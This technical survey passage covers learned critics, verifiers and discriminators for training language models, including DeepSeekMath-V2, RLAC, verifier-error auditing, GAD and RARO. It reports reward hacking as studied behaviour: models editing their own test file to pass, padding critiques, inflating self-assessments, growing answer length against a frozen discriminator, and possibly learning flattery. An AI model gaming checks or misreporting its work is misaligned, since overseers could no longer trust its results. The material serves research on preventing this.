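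On AlpacaEval 2.0, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 9.94% after the initial training, 15.38% after one round of self-rewarding and 20.44% after two. The model did not improve at mathematics or logical reasoning, and *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes self-rewarding methods as poor at mathematics. A model that cannot solve a problem often can't recognise the correct solution either. Two rounds are too few to show whether the judge's remaining errors would eventually outweigh the gains.

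URPO, the method of Lu and colleagues, trains one model to both answer and judge in a single GRPO run that includes human preference data. Each batch can mix three kinds of data. On reasoning problems, a program checks the answer. On preference data, the model scores a set of answers whose correct ranking is known, and its reward is Kendall's τ, the share of pairs it orders correctly minus the share it orders wrongly. If the correct order is A, B, C and the model scores them 8, 9 and 5, it orders two pairs correctly and one wrongly, so the reward is 0.33. On open-ended instructions, the model writes eight answers, scores them all in a single prompt, and trains on those scores. These instructions are added only after 100 steps, by which point the model has had some training in judging.

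With equal parts of all three, the Qwen2.5-7B policy scored 44.84 on AlpacaEval, compared with 42.24 when a separate, frozen judge supplied the rewards. It scored 16.46 on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 12.08 under the frozen judge.

Lu and colleagues then left out one kind of data at a time and tested the model as a judge on RewardBench.

| Training data | RewardBench average |
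|---|---|
| None (base model) | 57.22 |
| Reasoning and open-ended instructions | 62.39 |
| Preferences and open-ended instructions | 84.70 |
| Preferences and reasoning | 85.15 |
| Preferences only, as a separate judge | 83.55 |

Without preference data, the model remained a poor judge, even though that run included plenty of verified reasoning problems. This result is a warning for K2's approach too, although K2's critic started with preference data. Lu and colleagues conclude that a base model cannot bootstrap a reliable judge from its own scores alone.

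The same results give little support to the idea that judging its own answers makes a model a better judge. The model that scored 85.15 had no open-ended instructions in its training mixture, so it never trained on its own scores, and it reached only 31.43 on AlpacaEval. Lu and colleagues don't report a RewardBench score for the mixture that produced 44.84. They also don't report an AlpacaEval score for the run without preferences, so it is unclear how much its answers deteriorated under such a weak judge.

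## Proof, fact and code critics whose verdicts are checked

A short biography can contain 30 factual claims, and checking all of them in every biography a policy writes during training takes a lot of work. Checking one claim, such as where someone was born, takes a single look-up. Similarly, no quick test can establish that a long written proof is sound or that a program handles every input, but a reader can confirm that one step divides by zero, and a computer can run the program on one input. A critic that identifies a specific fault therefore gives developers something to test, which a rubric score or a model's judgement of its own answer usually does not.

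Some mathematics needs no learned critic, because Lean, a proof assistant, can check proofs written in its own formal language. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes several generations of provers trained on feedback from proof assistants. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) extends this to problems with several possible answers, and gives a reward of at least 1 whenever Lean accepts the proof. But Lean can't check a proof written in ordinary language. A program can compare the final answer with a known one, but this also rewards correct answers reached by bad reasoning, and many proofs have no final answer.

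### A verifier for written proofs

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a critic for such proofs, which they call a verifier, and then used it to train a prover. They collected 17,503 contest problems and had an earlier DeepSeek model write and revise proofs. Mathematicians scored a random sample of the proofs, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to a proof with a fatal error or serious gap.

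The verifier reads a problem and a proof, lists the faults it finds and gives a score. Its training reward was

format × (1 − |s′ − s|),

where s′ is the verifier's score, s is the mathematician's, and "format" is 1 if the response follows the required layout and 0 otherwise. Scoring a proof 0.5 when the mathematician gave it 0 earns 0.5.

This reward doesn't depend on the list of faults. If a proof deserves 0, the verifier can give it 0, justify the score with a fault that doesn't exist, and still earn the full reward. Such a verifier would mislead a prover trying to repair its proof.

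### Checking the reported faults

Mathematicians therefore also graded the verifier's analyses on whether the reported faults existed and justified the score. Shao, Luo and colleagues trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict these grades. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so an analysis graded 0 received no reward even if its score was right.

With this check, the average quality score of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its own scores remained as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier both supplied the reward and measured the improvement, so the increase is a gain in proxy score. Only new grades from mathematicians could have confirmed how much of it was real.

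The meta-verifier assesses only the faults that the verifier reports, so it can catch a false alarm but not a missed fault. When a mathematician has scored the proof, comparing the verifier's score with the mathematician's reveals the omission, and a verifier that gives 1 to a proof worth 0 receives no reward. For unscored proofs, the method needs another way to find missed faults.

### A prover that grades its own work

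The prover's basic reward is the verifier's score. When asked to write a proof and assess it in the same response, the prover tended to call its proof correct even if the verifier easily found faults. Shao, Luo and colleagues therefore rewarded accurate self-assessment:

reward = format × [0.76 s + 0.24 (1 − |s′ − s|) m].

Here, s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the prover's own score, and m is the meta-verifier's grade for the self-assessment. If the format is correct and m is 1, the rewards are as follows.

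| Verifier's score | Prover's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Admitting that a proof fails earns a little, and repairing it earns much more.

Each round of training began with the verifier, then moved to the prover, which started from the verifier's parameters. From the second round on, the verifier started from a model that combined proving and verifying skills. The verifier stayed fixed while the prover trained, as in other methods that retrain the reward model in rounds.

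### Labelling harder proofs automatically

As the prover improves, its mistakes get subtler, and the verifier may miss them in a single reading. Proofs with such mistakes are the most useful for training the verifier, but mathematicians take a long time to label them. Shao, Luo and colleagues replaced this labeling with extra computation.

For each new proof, the verifier writes many independent analyses. When an analysis reports a fault, the meta-verifier assesses that analysis several times, and it counts as valid if most assessments confirm the fault. If enough valid analyses give the lowest score the proof received, that score becomes the proof's label. If no analysis reporting a fault is valid, the label is 1. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to mathematicians.

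If one analysis has a 10% chance of finding a particular error, thirty independent analyses would all miss it only about 4% of the time. But if the verifier never recognises that type of error, more analyses won't help. The flawed proof enters the training data with a perfect score, and the next verifier learns to accept it.

The last two rounds of training used only automatic labels. Shao, Luo and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with experts' judgements in quality checks, but they give no agreement rate.

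### Contest results

For the hardest problems, the finished model began with 64 proofs and wrote 64 analyses of each. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 analyses. Mathematicians graded the highest-scoring proofs.

| Contest | Fully solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
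| Putnam 2024 | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The model scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, where the best human score was 90. These grades are also the best evidence that the verifier worked, because they came from outside the training loop. Every problem that the mathematicians considered fully solved had a proof that passed all 64 checks. For the others, the model usually identified the real faults in its own proof. But 24 problems are too few to reveal rare blind spots. Shao, Luo and colleagues also don't report results for a prover trained without the meta-verifier, so the meta-verifier's contribution is unknown.

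DeepSeekMath-V2 beat OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in every category on 91 easier problems. This comparison is less informative because DeepSeekMath-V2's own verifier did the scoring, which gives an obvious advantage to a model trained to satisfy it.

### A critic rewarded for finding real errors

*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), short for Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic, has a critic name the most likely flaw in each output and uses an external validator to test the claim. If the flaw is real, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the policy gets 0, and otherwise the rewards are reversed. Training the critic this way requires no expert grades.

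An output is fully correct only if it passes every relevant check. If R(c) is 1 when the output passes check c and 0 when it fails, the minimum of R(c) over all checks shows whether it passes them all. A perfect critic would always pick a failing check if one existed, so running that check alone would give the same value as this minimum. A real critic sometimes misses the flaw, and the policy then receives a reward of 1 for a faulty output.

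Wu and colleagues first trained models to write short biographies. The policy wrote ten about each person, and the critic flagged four claims in each biography as suspect, giving the sentence number for each claim. The validator checked that the sentence really made the claim, so the critic could not be rewarded for inventing one, and then compared the claim with Wikipedia. DPO trained the policy to prefer biographies that passed to ones that failed, and the critic to prefer flags the validator upheld to ones it rejected.

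The RLAC paper compares RLAC with FactTune-FS, which checks every claim, and with training against ArmoRM, a fixed reward model. For eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B, it reports FactScore, the share of a biography's claims that are correct.

| Method | Correct claims | Incorrect claims | FactScore | Validator calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 22.51 | 11.97 | 0.653 | none |
| ArmoRM | 23.31 | 8.92 | 0.723 | none |
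| FactTune-FS | 25.10 | 3.84 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.33 | 3.03 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

RLAC made 5.7 times fewer validator calls than FactTune-FS, and 4.4 times fewer for four-sentence biographies, which had fewer claims to skip. The improvement in accuracy is less certain than the reduction in calls, but it also appeared when Wu and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen3-4B three times with each method. RLAC averaged 0.831 and FactTune-FS 0.793, with standard deviations of about 0.016. Both methods used FactScore's Wikipedia checker for training and testing, so the test would not penalise a policy for exploiting that checker's errors.

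Freezing the critic raised the smaller model's FactScore slightly, from 0.817 to 0.825, but its biographies averaged 17.8 correct claims instead of 21.6 because the policy had learned to say less. Wu and colleagues consider the higher score superficial, though a reader who cares mainly about avoiding errors might prefer these biographies, which averaged 3.8 incorrect claims instead of 4.8. The critic's success rate shows more clearly that the frozen critic had become stale. Late in training, the policy passed about 81% of its checks, compared with about 60% of the updated critic's. Replacing the validator's verdicts with random ones lowered the FactScore to 0.607, below the untrained model's 0.619, so updating the critic doesn't help without a reliable validator.

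### Tests for programs

For programming problems, the critic writes an input that it predicts will make the policy's program fail. The validator runs the program and a reference solution on that input and counts different outputs as a failure.

The dataset had no reference solutions, so Wu and colleagues had another language model write them and kept only those that passed the dataset's existing tests. A reference could still be wrong on the unusual inputs that a good critic looks for. The validator would then reject a correct program or accept one that shared the error. References written by GPT-4o gave similar improvements, so the gains don't depend on one model's mistakes.

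RLAC used 2,000 training problems, about 9% of those available to the other methods. The average scores on five families of coding benchmarks were as follows.

| Training method | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B base model | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B chat model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8 | 55.1 |
| Fixed reward model | 49.1 | 55.3 |
| All existing tests | 52.3 | 55.9 |
| RLAC | 53.2 | 56.6 |

RLAC ran 192,000 tests during training, compared with 7.86 million for the method that used all existing tests. Tests take little compute to run, so the lower count matters less here than it did for biographies. The critic's ability to write tests that the dataset lacks is more important.

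When Wu and colleagues froze this critic, the share of its tests that exposed real bugs fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds. When they kept updating it, the share stayed above 39%. Updating had little effect on the programs, which scored 93.3% on the 164-problem HumanEval benchmark with the updated critic and 92.1% with the frozen one, a difference of two problems.

### Checking a judge's reasons

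A judge can also reach the right verdict for bad reasons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied judges that choose the better of two answers and write a critique to explain the choice. A judge that guesses is right half the time. When the judges chose correctly, the critique was still flawed in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44% for one 7-billion-parameter judge. Rewarding only the choice therefore rewards some flawed critiques, the same weakness as rewarding only DeepSeek's proof scores.

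Wang, Wang and colleagues added a bonus when the judge's choice was right and its critique made the same main points as a human critique. Human critiques are scarce, so they trained another model, MetaRM, to predict the reward on comparisons without human critiques. In the online version, each training step first updates MetaRM on the judge's latest critiques of comparisons that have human critiques. MetaRM then scores the judge's critiques of the other comparisons.

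They tested this by hiding half of the human critiques in a dataset. The judges' average accuracy on seven benchmarks was as follows.

| Reward where no human critique was available | Qwen judge, 7 billion parameters | Llama judge, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choice only | 53.5% | 61.7% |
| Frozen MetaRM | 54.9% | 62.7% |
| MetaRM updated at every step | 55.5% | 63.6% |

Updating MetaRM during training added 0.6 and 0.8 points, less than the frozen version had already gained. The frozen MetaRM became less accurate as training continued, while the updated one stayed accurate. But updating too aggressively, with twice the learning rate and two passes over each batch, reduced the Qwen judge's score to 54.1%, below its score with a frozen MetaRM. Retraining a summarisation reward model too often had also lowered results.

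Comparing the judge's critiques with human ones did not prevent reward hacking, because a language model had to decide whether two critiques matched. When the bonus depended on how many human points the judge covered, the judge learned to list as many criticisms as possible. A measure that also penalised irrelevant points worked better, but after long training the judge began repeating critiques. The researchers then told the matching model to check for repetition.

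The researchers also tested whether language models could assess critiques without seeing a human critique of the same answer. On 49 examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the researchers' labels 73% of the time, and GPT-5-mini 49%. When the models compared each critique's main points with those of a human critique, agreement rose to 92% and 86%. The sample is small and covers general chat answers, but it suggests that checking a critique is not always easy. DeepSeek's meta-verifier had the advantage of training on mathematicians' grades.

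### Errors that the verifier accepts

Testing a critic's complaints removes false alarms, so the main remaining danger is that the critic accepts a faulty output. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses this case mathematically for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check gives each output a reward of 1 or 0. The paper assumes that the verifier stays fixed and accepts every correct output, but also some incorrect ones.

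Let p be the probability that the verifier accepts an output, and q the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. The probability of a correct output is p(1 − q). If p rises from 0.6 to 0.7 while q rises from 0.2 to 0.35, the reward rises but the probability of a correct output falls from 0.48 to 0.455.

Moya and colleagues derive when q grows. If p_H is the probability of an accepted error and p_G that of a correct output, the logarithm of p_H/p_G changes at the rate

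p(1 − p)[(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖²].

Each s is the direction to change the policy's parameters to make one group more likely: accepted errors (H), correct outputs (G) or rejected outputs (N). The left-hand term in the brackets is positive if making correct outputs more likely relative to rejected ones also makes accepted errors more likely relative to correct outputs. The right-hand term is never negative and grows with q, because errors that are already common have more influence on the update.

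In the simplest case, the policy chooses among three outputs, one from each group, with a separate parameter for each. The rate is then (1 − p)(p_H − p_G), so accepted errors gain on correct outputs only if they are already more common. In larger simulations, accepted errors could overtake correct outputs even when they started out less common. When 10% of accepted outputs were wrong at the start, correctness rose throughout. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the start.

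No monitor can detect from the training logs alone whether a verifier has accepted wrong outputs. Two runs with the same verifier and the same random choices could receive the same verdicts even if every accepted output is correct in one run and some are wrong in the other. The policy would make the same updates in both, so the logs would be identical.

No adjustment based on the logs alone can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also risking correct outputs. If the accepted errors were correct and the correct outputs were errors, the logs would be the same, so the same adjustment would suppress the correct outputs. KL penalties and more verdicts from the same verifier can't remove this ambiguity.

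The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every possible set of errors. Knowledge of the task can exclude some of these sets, so a learned check can help if it adds knowledge that the verifier lacks. DeepSeek's meta-verifier gained such knowledge from mathematicians' grades, but the automatic labels in the last two rounds added none.

### How much auditing is enough

Moya and colleagues propose auditing some accepted outputs to find out whether they are correct. Simply penalising the errors found can also make correct outputs less likely, because both depend on the same parameters. They therefore add to each update the correction

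−λ P∇p_A,

where ∇p_A is the direction that most increases the probability of the audited errors, λ sets the correction's strength, and P removes any part that would speed up or slow down the growth in acceptance. Total acceptance then grows at its usual rate, so any probability that the correction takes from accepted errors goes to correct outputs.

If the audits cover every accepted error and the correction is strong enough, the share of errors at time t is at most

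e^(−λκt) q(0) + (D/4λκ)(1 − e^(−λκt)).

D is an upper limit on how strongly the verifier's reward pushes towards errors, and κ measures how effectively the correction opposes that push. The initial errors fade, but continued pressure can sustain an error share of up to D/4λκ. Doubling λ halves this maximum share if D and κ stay the same.

Partial audits can also work if discouraging the errors they find also discourages the ones they miss. Auditing randomly chosen outputs gives the right correction on average, although the correction is noisy when the sample is small. This guarantee does not cover outputs that the auditors have no chance of selecting.

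Moya and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model. The model had to replace six digits with pairs of digits according to a rule, but the verifier checked only the last pair. Each prompt also contained a hint with a correct last pair and errors before it, so copying the hint earned the reward. The model first trained on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% accepted errors and 40% rejected answers, then trained with GRPO for 20 rounds. The researchers repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

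Without audits, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing every accepted answer and applying the correction raised correctness to 97.2%. Auditing a random quarter of them raised it to 95.2%.

A quarter was enough for a task with frequent errors, an obvious shortcut and perfectly accurate audits, but that is not a general rule. If one kind of error appears in one accepted output in 10,000, an audit of 250 outputs has only about a 1 in 40 chance of finding an example. The error does little harm while it is that rare, and audits become more likely to find it as it spreads. Proofs are harder to audit because the mathematician checking them can also miss a subtle error.

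## Discriminators that train language models on example answers

Many tasks have no test for good results but plenty of examples of them, such as well-received answers on a forum or bug fixes that developers accepted. During supervised fine-tuning, a model always continues text that an expert wrote. Afterwards it has to continue its own text, and a small mistake can lead to situations that no example covers. Training with a discriminator avoids this mismatch because the model writes whole answers itself, and the discriminator scores them by how closely they resemble the examples.

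### Imitation as an adversarial game

In 2016, Ho and Ermon introduced generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which replaces the real images in a GAN with recordings of an expert's behaviour. The discriminator learns to tell the expert's actions from the learner's, and its output becomes the learner's reward in reinforcement learning. Unlike the training of the Atari agents, this method doesn't need labellers to compare clips.

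GAIL's discriminator is of little use once training ends. If the learner matches the expert perfectly, the best discriminator returns 0.5 for everything, and a new agent would learn nothing from that score. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which Fu, Luo and Levine introduced in 2017, tried to recover a reward that developers could reuse. It builds the learner's own probability of taking an action, π, into the discriminator:

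D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π).

Discriminator training adjusts only f. When the learner matches the expert, D is 0.5 only if exp(f) equals π, so f still ranks actions by how likely the expert is to take them. The method then splits f into a reward for each situation and a term for how promising the situation is, so that the reward can be used to train agents in a changed environment. The proof that this recovers the expert's true reward relies on strong assumptions, including that the environment has no randomness.

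### Generative Adversarial Distillation

For a language model, the expert is often a stronger language model. Distillation trains a small student model to imitate this teacher, and works most directly when the student can match the teacher's probability for every word. But companies that sell access to their best models often provide only text. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained a discriminator to make up for the missing probabilities. Their method, Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), comes from Microsoft Research. The teacher was OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat, which answered 200,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. The students were open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

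The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an added layer that outputs a single number, D. If the teacher's answer to a prompt is t and the student's is s, the discriminator minimises

loss = −log σ(D(t) − D(s)).

This is the Bradley-Terry loss for reward models, with the teacher's answer always used in place of the answer people preferred. Ye, Dong and colleagues also tried the usual GAN loss, which classifies each answer separately. A 3-billion-parameter student trained that way scored a point lower on their main test.

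Training begins with a warm-up, one pass through the data in which the student learns to imitate the teacher's answers word by word and the discriminator learns to score them above the student's. Two adversarial passes follow. At each step, the student writes eight answers to every prompt in the batch, and GRPO updates it using the discriminator's scores as rewards. The discriminator then trains on these answers, each paired with the teacher's, so it gets fresh labels at every step without new human judgements or further calls to the teacher.

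### A frozen discriminator against a co-trained one

Ye, Dong and colleagues tested whether these updates mattered. They trained a student on the teacher's answers for one pass, froze it, and trained a discriminator on its output for two passes. They then froze the discriminator and used it as the reward.

After about 300 steps, the student trained against the frozen discriminator began reward hacking, with answers of up to 1,300 tokens. The teacher's answers to the test prompts averaged 329 tokens. The co-trained student showed no such behaviour throughout training. The frozen discriminator had been trained on this task for two passes, but all its examples came from the student before reinforcement learning.

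Answers still grew longer with co-training. The 14-billion-parameter student averaged 322 tokens on the main test before distillation and 439 after GAD, a third more than its teacher. Ye, Dong and colleagues also reported only the saved version of each student with the best test-judge score among those with acceptable answer lengths. The comparison is good evidence that updating the discriminator prevents runaway growth in length, but weaker evidence that it removes a preference for longer answers.

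### Scores from an AI judge

The main scores come from GPT-4o, which wrote a reference answer to each prompt, then rated both that answer and the student's out of ten on qualities including level of detail. The reported score is the student's rating as a percentage of the two ratings' sum, so 50 means a tie. These are the results on prompts from the same source as the training data, where the teacher scored 51.7.

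| Student | Before distillation | Supervised fine-tuning | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 |

The largest student scored slightly higher than its teacher, but the scale barely separates them. Before distillation, that student was only 1.7 points behind, which is about half a point out of ten if the reference gets an 8. The judge may also have favoured GAD's longer answers for their detail. Human evaluators preferred GAD to both the original models and the fine-tuned ones, with win rates above 50% and loss rates below 30% in almost every comparison, but they did not compare the students with the teacher.

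On three sets of prompts from other sources, fine-tuning helped the students little and sometimes made them worse, while GAD improved every student. The fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter student shared more short word sequences with the teacher than the GAD student did but scored lower, so copying the teacher's phrases evidently accounts for little of the benefit.

The warm-up kept the two models evenly matched. Skipping it for the student lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 50.8 to 49.7, which Ye, Dong and colleagues attribute to a discriminator that could tell the answers apart too easily. Skipping it for the discriminator lowered the score to 49.0, no better than fine-tuning alone. Doubling the discriminator's size to 14 billion parameters did not help either, giving a score of 50.5. Larger reward models had withstood optimisation better in the gold-model experiments, but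 those models predicted preferences between one policy's answers. A discriminator can use extra capacity to find more ways of telling two models apart, whether or not the differences matter.

### A reward that moves with the student

Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, a paper from Meta, derive what GAD's discriminator would measure if it were ideal. Its score for an answer y to a prompt x is

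D*(x, y) = log[τ(y|x) / q(y|x)] + c(x),

where τ is the teacher's probability of writing y, and q is the probability of y among the student answers used to train the discriminator, which the paper calls negatives. The term c(x) is the same for every answer to the prompt, so it has no effect on GRPO.

The paper's example has only two kinds of answer, A and B. The teacher writes A 80% of the time, and the student writes it 20% of the time. The ideal score for A exceeds that for B by log(0.8/0.2) − log(0.2/0.8), or 2.77. If the student then overshoots and writes A 90% of the time, the gap becomes −0.81, and B earns the higher reward. A discriminator frozen at the start would still score A 2.77 higher than B, so the student would maximise its reward by never writing B.

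GAD's frozen run may have failed for this reason. All of Ye, Dong and colleagues' fine-tuned students wrote slightly shorter answers than the teacher on the main test, so a discriminator trained on such students could have learned to favour longer answers. Nothing would then have corrected that preference once the answers became too long.

A discriminator trained only on the latest answers has the opposite problem. It can forget earlier faults, as GAN discriminators do. Ma and colleagues store 4,096 recent comparisons and draw half of every discriminator batch from them. The total batch size stays the same, and the student still trains only on its fresh answers. If half of the stored answers in the example are A, then A makes up 35% of the mixed batch and the gap shrinks from 2.77 to 2.01.

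With only two possible scores, this change would not affect the student, because GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels it. Ma and colleagues note that old negatives affect training only if they change the order or relative spacing of the scores, which can happen when there are more than two kinds of answer.

Old negatives can also delay a correction. Suppose the student already writes A too often, at 90% of the time, but the stored half of the batch still contains equal numbers of A and B. A then still gets an advantage of 0.54. Ma and colleagues prove that mixing in old answers makes the reward more accurate if it reduces random variation by more than it adds bias, but they assume this condition instead of measuring it. Their store covers only about the last 16 steps, so its contents are rarely far out of date, but it also can't preserve what the discriminator learned about faults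 from hundreds of steps earlier.

Ma and colleagues trained a Qwen and a Llama student, with three random seeds for each method, and had three language models judge the answers. Averaged over four sets of prompts, the students scored 1.0 to 2.0 points higher than with ordinary GAD, depending on the student and the judge. Scores rose in all 24 combinations of student, judge and prompt set. They acknowledge that these 24 results are not independent, because the judges rated the same answers.

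The discriminator also became steadier. In one run of 748 updates, its accuracy on new pairs fell below 50% six times under ordinary GAD and once with stored answers. Below 50%, it scores the student's answer above the teacher's in most pairs. The six dips made up less than 1% of the updates, so they probably explain only a small part of the gain.

### Good discrimination, poor training signal

A discriminator can always rank the teacher's answer above the student's and still give the student little to learn from. GRPO compares a student's answers only with each other, so it learns nothing from them if they all get the same score. The discriminator's loss instead compares each of the student's answers with the teacher's. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* that, for any fixed average of the student's scores, this loss is lowest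 when those scores are all equal.

Suppose the discriminator scores the teacher's answer 2 and two student answers 0 each, giving an average loss of 0.127. If it instead scores the better student answer 1 and the worse one −1, the students' average score is still 0, but the average loss rises to 0.181. The loss therefore penalizes the discriminator for distinguishing between the two student answers, even though training the student requires that distinction.

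This is compatible with the log-ratio formula, which gives different scores to different answers. The formula describes a discriminator with unlimited data, including every answer the teacher might have given. In practice, the teacher supplies one answer per prompt and the student rarely writes the same text, so the discriminator has to infer from other prompts which of the student's answers is more like the teacher's.

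Cui and colleagues measured the effect in a GAD run with a 3-billion-parameter student. They counted a group of eight answers as nearly flat if the standard deviation of its scores was less than 15% of the standard deviation of all scores at the same step. About 8.5% of groups were nearly flat, and the share did not fall during training. GRPO's rescaling magnifies the accidental differences in these groups. For a 1-billion-parameter student, doubling the number of answers per prompt lowered the share only from 8.0% to 6.8%.

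Their remedy adds a penalty to the discriminator's loss that pulls the scores in each group towards the spacing of a normal distribution. The method also raises the size of each standardised score to the power 1.5 before GRPO computes the advantages, which widens the larger gaps. Fewer than 2% of groups then had nearly equal scores, and all of these groups consisted of eight identical answers. With Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, the student scored 50.19, up from 48.44 under GAD.

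The penalty requires the same spread whether or not the answers differ in quality, so some of the distinctions it creates could be arbitrary. Used alone, it lowered the score to 47.52 after one adversarial pass, but after two passes the score was 49.60, compared with 48.52 for GAD. The combination scored highest in both cases, and human evaluations showed the same trend as the AI judge's scores.

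### Learning to reason from demonstrations

An expert's final answer usually omits the thinking behind it, so a model that imitates the text learns little about how to reach the answer. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) lets the policy reason freely and shows the critic only the policy's answer. The method, RARO, needs neither human preferences nor a program that checks answers.

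The critic receives a question and two answers, one from the expert and one from the policy, without being told which is which. It writes out its reasoning, then either picks one as the expert's or declares a tie. The same language model serves as both critic and policy, with different instructions for each role, and a single GRPO update trains it on both.

On the mathematical tasks, the critic receives a reward of 1 for identifying the expert's answer and 0.55 for declaring a tie. The policy receives 1 if the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's and 0.6 if the critic declares a tie. If the two answers are identical, guessing gives the critic 0.5 on average, so it does better to declare a tie, and the policy receives 0.6. Leaving ties aside, a wrong answer would give the policy a higher average reward only if the critic mistook it for the expert's more than 60% of the time.

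Cai and colleagues tested RARO on Countdown puzzles, general mathematics problems from the DeepMath dataset, and poetry. In the Countdown puzzles, the model had to combine four given numbers in a calculation that makes 24. GPT-5 supplied the example solutions for Countdown, and published poems served as the examples for poetry. GPT-5 also judged how often a model's poem was better than the published one.

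| Training | Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | DeepMath, 7 billion | Poems, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Program that checks answers | 57.7% | 66.2% | not available |

RARO nearly matched training with the checking program on Countdown, where verifying a solution takes one short calculation. On DeepMath, where judging an answer can require solving the problem, it achieved about 60% of the gain from training with the program. It also needed more training steps, because the critic first had to learn to judge answers.

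The critic remained useful after training, which was also a goal for the rewards learned by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. The 7-billion-parameter model answered each DeepMath problem 16 times, and the critic chose one answer by knockout tournament. This raised accuracy from 57.8% to 68.4%.

Keeping past answers mattered more in RARO than in GAD. RARO stores all of them and draws half of the critic's examples from this store. When Cai and colleagues removed the store, the policy cycled through tricks that the critic no longer recognized. The reward swung sharply after about 300 steps, and eventually the critic output a tie every time, which stopped all learning. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 35.4% accuracy on DeepMath without the store and 41.3% with it. Even with the store, the rewards oscillated during poetry training.

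### A discriminator beside a correctness check

If a program can check part of what matters, the discriminator only has to cover the rest. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, multiply the two signals:

reward = correctness × D,

where correctness is 1 or 0 and D is the discriminator's probability that a person, or whoever supplied the examples, produced the answer. An answer that fails the check earns nothing, however natural it looks. Among answers that pass, those that resemble the examples earn more. RLAC also combined a trained critic with an outside check, but used the check to test the critic's accusations.

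In one task, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model repaired faulty programs. Training on test results alone made it rewrite whole programs, although its instructions forbade this. Adding the discriminator made its edits about as small as human ones and raised the share of programs it repaired from 50% to 65%. Training with the discriminator alone also kept the edits small, but it did not raise the share of successful repairs. The size of an edit is visible in the text, but it is much harder to tell from the text whether the repaired program works.

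Another task tested reward hacking. The model had to solve an arithmetic puzzle in one file and return a second file, containing the test, unchanged. The training reward came from running the model's solution against the model's own copy of the test, so the model could easily pass by altering the test. Training on this reward alone led the model to cheat in more than 96% of its answers, even with a KL penalty. Training on the product of the two signals cut cheating to 1% and raised real accuracy from 20% to 60%.

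Cheating briefly increased around step 30 of that run, then fell to almost zero. Damani and colleagues suggest that once cheating became common, the discriminator learned to associate it with the model's answers and lowered its reward. Adding the two signals instead of multiplying them made little difference to the repaired programs but did not prevent cheating, because a model could receive the full reward for passing the test even when the discriminator scored its answer low.

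In a third task, story writing, an AI judge replaced the correctness check. After training on the judge's verdicts alone, more than half of the stories had an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of human stories. Adding the discriminator kept the stories more varied and still raised their win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%, slightly below the rate with the judge alone. A stronger judge, GPT-5.5, measured these rates.

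Damani and colleagues found that training was steadier when the discriminator for stories read a short description of each story's plot, style and tone instead of the full text. When it read the full text, it relied heavily on length, and the stories swung between longer and shorter as the policy responded. Using descriptions also means that somebody has to decide in advance which kinds of resemblance count.

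### Resemblance in place of quality

The teacher's answers give GAD's discriminator an external reference at every step, but its labels record only who wrote each answer. If the teacher flatters users more than the student does, flattery helps the discriminator tell them apart, so the student is rewarded for flattering users. When the student is right and the teacher is wrong, the labels still rank the teacher's answer higher. Updating the discriminator more often would only make it better at identifying who wrote an answer, not at judging the answer's quality.

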